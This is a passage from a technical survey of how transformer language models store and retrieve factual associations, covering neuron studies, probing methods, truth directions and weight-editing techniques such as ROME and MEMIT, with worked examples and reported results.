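In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) randomly picked 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and graduate students could identify at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. Texts that activated lower-layer neurons often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while those that activated upper-layer neurons more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

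The researchers then decoded each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word matched the one that came next in the neuron's strongest example. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to about 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004 per cent for random guessing. Values therefore carry information about the next word, although most neurons failed this strict test.

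Neurons also work in large groups. A typical text activated 10 to 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output was not the top word of any single neuron, so a model could produce "Kingston" even if no neuron had "Kingston" as its top word.

Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the model's own key-value units with the output of sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's vectors into more readable features. As its title indicates, the autoencoders' features are only slightly easier to interpret.

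### Knowledge neurons

The patterns in that study were mostly phrases and topics. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the bolder claim that a handful of neurons express a particular fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ____".

They raised a neuron's activation from 0 to its normal level w in small steps and added up the effect on P, the probability of "Dublin":

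score = w · ∫ P′(αw) dα, for α from 0 to 1

If nothing else changes, a neuron's score equals the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of the same fact.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. That figure is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted a threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. The neurons' effects are more informative. Switching them off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital, and weakly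 to one that called it an iconic destination.

Dai and colleagues rewrote the values of about four neurons in BERT to favour a different answer, and that answer became BERT's top answer in 34.4 per cent of attempts. The same change to random neurons never worked.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. It picked out one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which is not plural but appears more often before plural nouns. The neuron seemed to respond to which words tend to occur together, not to the grammatical rule.

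Switching off these neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong form. Niu and colleagues also cite other researchers' tests on facts, in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to hold when a word is replaced by a synonym or the relation is reversed, whereas a factual association only has to link a subject and a relation to an object. A neuron could contribute to the link between Ireland and Dublin and still respond to words that often occur together, because the model learned the link from such words. The low success rates are a bigger problem for the original claim, because they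 suggest that the neurons found by this search are only part of whatever produces the answer.

### Which sport does Michael Jordan play?

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain completely how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent.

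They simplified the model piece by piece and checked after each step whether it could still tell the sports apart. This produced a calculation with three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. For a name of two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum of one vector for "Michael" and another for "Jordan".
2. The next five MLP layers turn this sum into a vector that contains the sport.
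3. Later attention heads, above all one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The last stage was the easiest to explain. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear calculation taken from the weights of that one head and the output table, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. The lookup also worked nearly as well when the model read only the athlete's name, so it doesn't depend on a question about sport. This supports the earlier finding that models add facts to a subject's vector before they process the question.

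The middle stage is where the model uses what it has learned about each athlete, and it has to do more than add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If the basketball score were a sum of one number for the first name and one for the surname, then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If the two real players scored high, at least one of the invented players would too. The MLP layers therefore have to respond to the combination of first and last name. A single neuron can do this by activating only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present.

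Google DeepMind first tested whether many such neurons worked side by side, each recognising some athletes and adding everything the model knew about them. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan, but the researchers found almost no overlap across nine facts. Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers also reduced performance, so the layers seemed to build on one another's results. In the neurons that affected the answer most directly, typically only about 23 per cent of the response to the full name arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

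Their second idea was that the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. The random hidden layer in the construction by Garcia and colleagues works similarly. But the first few layers responded more strongly to known names, and the sport became gradually easier to read from one layer to the next. Pure scrambling would produce neither effect. A mixture of scrambling and lookup would fit these results, but the researchers say this version is extremely hard to disprove.

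The researchers did find a baseball neuron. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responds more strongly to the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. When they fixed its activation at the average level, the typical probability of "baseball" for baseball players fell from about 85 to 75 per cent, so the neuron helps, but the model can mostly do without it. The neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

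The team concluded that it had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup. The researchers had isolated five layers that still got 86 per cent of two-token names right, and they had every weight in those layers, but they could not describe the computation in steps that a person could understand. The computation is spread over many neurons and several layers, as we would expect from superposition.

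### Adding up partial answers

*Summing Up the Facts* looks at how a model puts its answer together at the end of the prompt. It mainly studies the same Pythia model, using 106 prompts and ten relations, including "has the capital city of". For each attention head, it measures how much of the score for the right answer comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

The paper calls a head a subject head if the subject's contribution is more than ten times as large as the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse is true. Mixed heads draw on both. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Replacing the relation heads' output with their output on prompts about other subjects did not reduce average performance, so these heads seem to contribute nothing specific to the subject. MLP layers at the last position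 behave similarly, raising the scores of many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

With invented scores, the Jamaica prompt could work like this:

| Next word | Score from "Jamaica" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| reggae | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| London | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Havana | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The subject alone favours "reggae", and the relation alone favours "London". If these were the only four words, softmax would give "Kingston" a probability of 26 per cent using the first column, 21 per cent using the second and 71 per cent using the total. Doubling all the scores would raise that last figure to 95 per cent. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that this is why a model can work well with heads that also promote wrong answers. These heads do little harm as long as the right answer has a much higher total score than the others.

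Some additivity follows from the residual stream, but the paper also provides evidence that the right answer often outscores the alternatives only when the components' scores are combined. It doesn't measure how important each type of head is, and it describes the boundary around mixed heads as somewhat arbitrary. The paper counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's top ten, although most correct answers ranked first.

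### A vector that turns countries into capitals

If the relation's contribution is the same for every country, it should be possible to move it from one prompt to another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this in GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers. (Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a fixed vector, and adding the difference between "Poland" and "Warsaw" to another country can lead to its capital.)

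The researchers decoded the vector at the last position after each layer. For a question about Poland, the top word was "Poland" for several layers and then switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19, when the MLP added its output. They saved that output and ran the model on a meaningless sequence, "table mug free China", repeated several times. When they replaced the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved output, "Beijing" became the top word, even though nothing in the sequence referred to capitals.

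In terms of the table, the saved vector supplies the "capital" column. It contains nothing specific to China, so the link to Beijing must come from the vector it is added to, from the output table, or from both.

The method often failed. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital typically rose from about tenth place to third, but reached first place in only 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues think the model had only weak associations for many less frequently mentioned countries. Sometimes the vector produced an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The vector had a weaker effect on capitals in the larger GPT-J, and the researchers found no sign of the mechanism for relations that aren't one-to-one.

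*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that this kind of arithmetic works only in the part of the vector space that represents meaning. A vector for "Jamaica" also contains information about the word's spelling and capital letter, which could interfere with the addition.

Hernandez and colleagues tested a more flexible formula in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

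o ≈ W s + b

where s is the subject's vector in a middle layer and o is the vector that produces the answer. The country-to-capital vector is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. They estimated W and b from a few examples, by measuring how small changes in s affected the model's output, and then applied them to other subjects. In GPT-J, the formula reproduced the model's own answer for more than 60 per cent of subjects in 48 per cent of the 47 relations tested. For the chief executives of companies, it never matched more than 6 per cent, although the model could name many of them. So GPT-J must extract some facts in a more complicated way.

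### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces an answer through readable features instead of neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that contains millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features directly raised the activation of which others, and how strongly they affected the answer.

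One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activate a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then raise the score of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

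To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place. The answer changed to "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swapping in features for other places, including China, also produced their capitals. This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step within a single forward pass, without writing "Texas" down. It also shows that a more capable model than Pythia adds two kinds of contribution together, as in the table above.

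The graph still simplifies what happens in the model. On its own, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, so each graph needs unexplained correction terms. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original model and doesn't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another. The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

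### From a few cases to a general account

A single case can show that a mechanism exists, or disprove a claim about all facts. The athlete study, for example, rules out the idea that models always store everything about a person in one shared set of neurons. But it takes many cases to show how common a mechanism is. It also remains unclear where the answer first appears, because the athlete study points to the subject and the work on GPT2-Medium points to the end of the prompt.

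In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found a pattern closer to GPT2-Medium's in two newer models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Attention mainly copied the subject to the last position, and MLP layers there raised the scores of all three answers. Late layers then lowered the scores of answers already given. After listing "Kingston" as a city in Jamaica, such a model would still raise Kingston's score at first, and would avoid repeating it only because late layers lowered that score again.

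The choice of facts probably makes recall look tidier than it is. Yan and Jia kept only the lists that were entirely correct, which left about 70 per cent of the countries but only 10 to 15 per cent of the artists and actors. The athlete study excluded athletes whose sport the model was unsure of. Its task was also much easier than choosing among about 200 capitals, since the model only had to tell three sports apart. *Summing Up the Facts* needed answers that a single token could identify, so it mostly used countries, cities and sports. A model could handle rarer facts or longer names differently.

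Beckmann proposes a measure that researchers could apply to a whole model instead of a few chosen prompts. For each output feature of a weight matrix, it divides the largest incoming weight by the sum of them all, ignoring signs:

connectivity ratio = max |wᵢ| / Σ |wᵢ|

A ratio close to 1 means one input feature almost entirely determines the output, as when "Jamaica" triggers "Kingston". A low ratio means many inputs combine to produce it. Beckmann hasn't tested whether real models divide neatly this way, and a test would first have to split their vectors into meaningful features.

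## Probing: reading facts from a model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as a country's capital, from a model's internal vectors. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Probing takes much less work than reverse-engineering, so researchers can apply it to thousands of facts at every layer. However, the results are hard to interpret because a probe has its own weights, which can also store facts.

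### A probe for capitals

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define in essence as

p = softmax(A h + b)

Here h is the model's vector at one token position after one layer, and A and b are the probe's weights. To train a probe for capitals, researchers could run a model on sentences about countries and save the vector at each country's name. A would have one row for each capital. A capital's score is the dot product of its row with h, plus its entry in b. Training adjusts A and b until "Kingston" scores highest on vectors for "Jamaica", "Havana" on those for "Cuba", and so on.

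This probe would almost certainly succeed, but that would prove very little. There are about 200 countries, and the vectors in gpt-oss-120b are 2,880 numbers long. With so many dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any pairing of countries and capitals, even a false one, as long as the vectors distinguish one country from another. Given the vector for Jamaica, it could output Kingston even if the model had never been trained on text about the city, because the probe itself would have learned the fact.

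### Control tasks and held-out countries

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

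They tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the one with the hidden layer could memorise almost any labels. A control for the capitals probe would assign countries random capitals. The probe would probably fit these too, which would show that it can memorise labels.

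*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes low selectivity as inconclusive because the internal states may still contain the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels can create a trivial task unlike real language. A control also detects only the shortcut it was designed for. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's reasoning lead to a right answer when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The paper's control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes still outperform it.

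Another safeguard is to test the probe on countries left out of its training. The capitals probe can't pass this test, because without Jamaica its "Kingston" row has no positive examples. Researchers can instead train a map that turns a country's vector into a capital's vector, then pick the capital whose vector is closest to the map's output. If a map trained only on other countries gives Kingston for Jamaica, it can't have memorised that pair.

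### What accuracy by layer shows

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and plot the accuracy. A rise suggests that the information has become easier to read by that layer, but the layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily where the model represents the information best. In ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because a probe could identify the word more easily there. Similarly, a capitals probe might do well on the first layers because they clearly represent the name "Jamaica", even though the model hasn't yet added anything about Kingston.

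### The logit lens

The logit lens avoids this trap because it involves no training. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the rescaling and output table that the model normally uses only after its last layer:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h at layer ℓ)

U is the model's own output table, so a high score for "Kingston" can't come from facts stored in a probe. The decodings in the two previous sections, such as the one that switched from "Poland" to "Warsaw", used this method or close variants.

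Fouilhé and colleagues used this method on prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the real one. After each layer, they compared the two cities' scores at the last position in the prompt. In every model family, a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the network. This shows roughly when one answer starts to score clearly higher at that position, but not when the capital first becomes available, because the vector at the country's name could contain it much earlier.

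The logit lens can also miss information. A middle layer might represent Kingston in directions that the output table doesn't read, leaving later layers to convert it. A trained probe could find Kingston in such a vector even though the lens doesn't.

### True and false statements about cities

A probe for truth needs only two labels, so researchers can easily test it on new countries or even new topics. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained such probes on sentences like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They read the vector at the full stop, where swapping states between prompts had affected the model's judgement of the whole sentence. Their simplest probe used the difference between two averages:

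θ = average vector of true statements − average vector of false statements

The probe classifies a statement as true if the dot product of the statement's centred vector with θ is positive. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were more than 95 per cent accurate on translations of Spanish words, which have little in common with the comparisons apart from being true or false.

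The probes could have been detecting how probable a statement was instead of whether it was true. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. On some sets of statements, especially negated ones, these probes did worse than chance at telling true from false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-weight model still ranked "France" as the most likely country, although that makes the sentence false. The truth probes must therefore have detected something besides probability.

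Negation caused problems for the truth probes too. A probe trained on positive statements may learn that Paris and France are closely associated. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false, so the probe wrongly classifies it as true. Training on both positive and negated statements helped.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this error in the early layers of a 32-layer Llama 3.1 model. They measured probes by AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on positive statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that it almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. Probes from the middle layers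 worked on both kinds. Testing only positive statements would have wrongly suggested that truth was readable at layer 4.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, but it counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable much later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting several cities. They conclude that truth probes work mainly for simple factual recall and become unreliable when a model has to compute and keep track of intermediate results.

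*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a truth direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, separating true from false helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. So the truth direction could depend on stored facts without being where the model stores them.

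### Moving a vector along the probe's direction

An intervention can test whether the model uses the direction a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark added this direction, θ, to the vectors of false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones.

They trained two probes on city statements in the 13-billion-weight model and tested both on Spanish translations. The probes classified the translations about equally well, but adding the difference between the averages had an effect of 0.77, while adding the direction from an ordinary logistic probe had an effect of only 0.13. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model makes much use of a probe's direction.

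Intervening along a direction can change a model's judgement of truth even when the direction doesn't represent truth. The direction from the probe trained on likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, although that probe was poor at judging truth overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction may have had this effect because true translations were also highly probable.

### Error signals in a model's own answers

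Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probes worked best on the model's internal states at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one Mistral model on quiz questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the end of the reply. The best method based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

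A probe at the end of the question, before the model had generated any answer, reached 0.76. Orgad and colleagues think this reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. A question's difficulty doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, so part of what an error probe detects may be unrelated to the fact itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites other work that traces much of the reported accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions.

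The probes also transferred poorly to other tasks, where they rarely did better than output probabilities unless the tasks were similar, such as different sets of factual questions. But using a probe to choose among 30 generated answers improved accuracy. The gains were largest on questions where the model did not clearly favor the right answer, in some cases reaching 30 to 40 percentage points.

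### Answers ranked first but never generated

An error signal could come from uncertainty, since a model may contain signs that "Havana" is wrong without linking Jamaica to Kingston. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared many possible answers to the same question. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

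They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and generated one more by taking the most likely token at each step. If the reference answer wasn't among them, they added it.

They scored each answer in four ways, three external and one internal. Two of the external scores used the model's probability of generating the answer, one of them adjusted for length. The third was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's vector after it had processed the question and answer. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

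The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. The best external score ranked only five of the eight pairs of correct and wrong answers in the right order.

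For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 random answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though the model had never generated it. The model might generate some of these answers with more attempts, but their absence still limited accuracy. Using the probe to choose among the generated answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. If the missing reference answers had been among the options, accuracy would have risen to 32.0 per cent.

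Calderon and colleagues, who built the WikiProfile benchmark, suggest that a better prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internal states. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of this knowledge is already visible in the output scores. They gave a model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid. It answered "YES" to every one, but the "YES" score usually exceeded the "NO" score by less when the conclusion was invalid. This gap separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using internal states.

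A constant bias of this kind can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because it wouldn't change the ranking of answers to the same question. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic, not recall, but another of their results is more relevant. When models generated their own answers, ten features of the answer text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, not with features like these. The reference answers they added came from a database, while the wrong answers came from the model, so the probe might have benefited from differences in wording. The evidence that models hold facts they rarely produce is still strong, but the 40 per cent figure may include something other than factual knowledge.

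These probes also read vectors that the model computed after it processed the proposed answer. They show that the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but not that "Kingston" was already available when it processed the word "Jamaica".

### Readable, used and stored

A linear probe can miss information that the model uses. For example, GPT-J could name companies' chief executives, but the linear methods in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* mostly could not recover those names.

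A probe can also read information that has little influence on the answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to read the correct option and another to read the option the model would choose. Both used the same internal states, but they often pointed to different options. On those questions, the correct answer was readable in the model but didn't determine its output.

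A probe can also read a fact at a later layer than the one that produced it. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 adds Kingston to the vector at "Jamaica". Later layers add to that vector without replacing it, so a probe might still read Kingston at layer 20, even if layer 20 neither stores nor uses the fact. If controls show that the probe didn't learn the fact itself, the first layer where it works indicates roughly when the fact became readable. The weights that store the fact could be in that layer or any earlier one.

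## Editing experiments: changing a stored fact and what that proves

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights, whereas a probe only reads its internal states. If researchers could alter one matrix so that a model named Spanish Town as Jamaica's capital, however the prompt was worded and without changing its answers about other countries, that would look like strong evidence that the matrix had stored the fact. Meng and colleagues made edits of this kind after their causal tracing experiments, and much of the later research extends or disputes their method.

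### The formula for one edit

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The key is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

Let K be a matrix whose columns are all the stored keys, and V a matrix of the matching values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the weights W with the smallest total squared error, which means that

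W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

To change one fact, they need new weights W′ that return exactly the new value v* for the key k*. Among all the matrices that do this, they want the one with the smallest error on the stored pairs. The standard method for finding a minimum under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

W′ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C leaves

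W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ

Because W′ k* has to equal v*, there is only one possible Λ, and the complete formula is

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. The vector C⁻¹ k* determines how much of that difference each key receives. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that k* receives the full difference.

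The theory section used the keys (1, 0) for Jamaica and (0.6, 0.8) for Cuba. For these two keys, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹ k* for Jamaica is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with Jamaica's own key is 1, and with Cuba's key it is

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

Jamaica's answer therefore changes completely from Kingston to Spanish Town, and Cuba's stays the same. Without C⁻¹, the formula would use Jamaica's key itself, which has a dot product of 0.6 with Cuba's. Cuba's output would then receive 60 per cent of the change and become Havana plus 0.6 Spanish Town minus 0.6 Kingston. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) describe C⁻¹ k* as the "unskewed" direction of the new key in their course notes, *Factual Association*.

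### Why other facts are only roughly safe

The example works perfectly because it has two keys in two dimensions. If we add Haiti, with the key (0.8, 0.6), no direction is perpendicular to both its key and Cuba's. The formula now gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.96). Haiti receives 22 per cent of the change and Cuba −17 per cent, compared with 80 and 60 per cent without C⁻¹. A real MLP layer probably holds far more keys than it has dimensions, so part of every edit reaches other facts.

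Nobody has a list of a trained model's keys either, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation patterns collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They included every token, not only the names of subjects. The estimate protects common patterns better than rare ones, so a country that seldom appears in the sample has little influence on the result.

The key for Jamaica also varies with the words before it. ROME averages the key over 20 short random texts that end in the subject's name. Using the name alone lowered the overall score in the main test from 89.2 to 86.1. If an unusual sentence produces a key far from the average, the edit may have less effect.

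The program finds the new value, v*, by search. It starts an ordinary forward pass, replaces the MLP's output at "Jamaica" with a trial vector, and adjusts that vector for up to 20 steps to make the new answer more probable. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's predictions after "Jamaica is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats Jamaica as a country. The program changes the weights only after this search. The search therefore selects v* for producing the desired output, which matters when interpreting a successful edit.

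### Rephrased questions and neighbouring facts

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model would not already assign a high probability. One places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the false answer, here Glasgow, a higher probability than the true one, first on the edited prompt and then on rephrased versions. They also tested prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, for which Ankara should still have the higher probability.

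The table gives the percentage of successes for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new statement, restricted to one layer. The knowledge neuron method, by Dai and colleagues, rewrites a few neurons.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
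| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning changed the fact but damaged facts about related subjects, whereas ROME left nearly all of them intact. In the larger GPT-J, ROME succeeded on 99.1 per cent of rephrased prompts, and the score for related subjects fell from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent.

These percentages count any lead for the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts, but by 62.7 points on rephrased prompts. The test for neighbours also works best for relations in which several subjects share an answer. Many organisations share Ankara as an answer, but no other country has Kingston as its capital, so an edit to Jamaica's capital would need a different test, such as asking for the capital of Cuba.

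Edits had mixed results in longer texts. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, and it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, it described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They more often judged the ROME texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

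ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The capital of Jamaica is" doesn't change how it completes "Spanish Town is the capital of", which needs a separate edit. The associative-memory theory predicts both this and the reversal curse.

### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. Instead of requiring each new answer to be exact, MEMIT minimises the combined error on old and new facts. The change to the weights is

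Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys for the new facts, R contains the differences between their new and old values, and C₀ represents the keys already in the memory. In the example with only Jamaica and Cuba, setting C₀ equal to C changes the Jamaica output to half Kingston and half Spanish Town, because the old Kingston fact still counts as something to preserve. Cuba's output stays the same. In practice, C₀ is an average over ordinary text multiplied by λ, which is typically 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that λ sets how strongly the edited matrix keeps its old associations relative to the new ones.

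MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the subject should have after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates after each layer because every change affects the layers above it.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The model then produced 96.7 per cent of them on the edited prompts and 89.7 per cent on rephrased ones, compared with about 26 per cent before the edits. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent before. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model produced 21.0 per cent of the inserted facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 per cent. However, the unrelated facts were random, and testing random facts detects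 less damage than testing closely related ones.

Damage can also build up when a model is edited repeatedly, as it would be if a company kept correcting it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's score for neighbouring facts fell continuously as the number of edits grew, with both ROME and MEMIT. The model also forgot some earlier edits, about a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

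Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting edits to directions that other facts don't use. They multiply the change Δ by a matrix P that removes any overlap with the protected keys K₀, so that

(W + Δ P) K₀ = W K₀

and the protected facts keep exactly the same values. With Cuba as the only protected key, the one free direction is (0.8, −0.6). This is the same direction as (1, −0.75), so AlphaEdit and ROME agree in the small example.

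For real models, Fang and colleagues used the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. A sample that large uses almost every direction at least a little, so they counted a direction as free if the sample used it less than a small cut-off. After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9 per cent of edited prompts, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. But the score for neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 per cent before the edits to 67.9 per cent. The proof of exact protection covers only keys in the sample and directions that the sample doesn't use at all.

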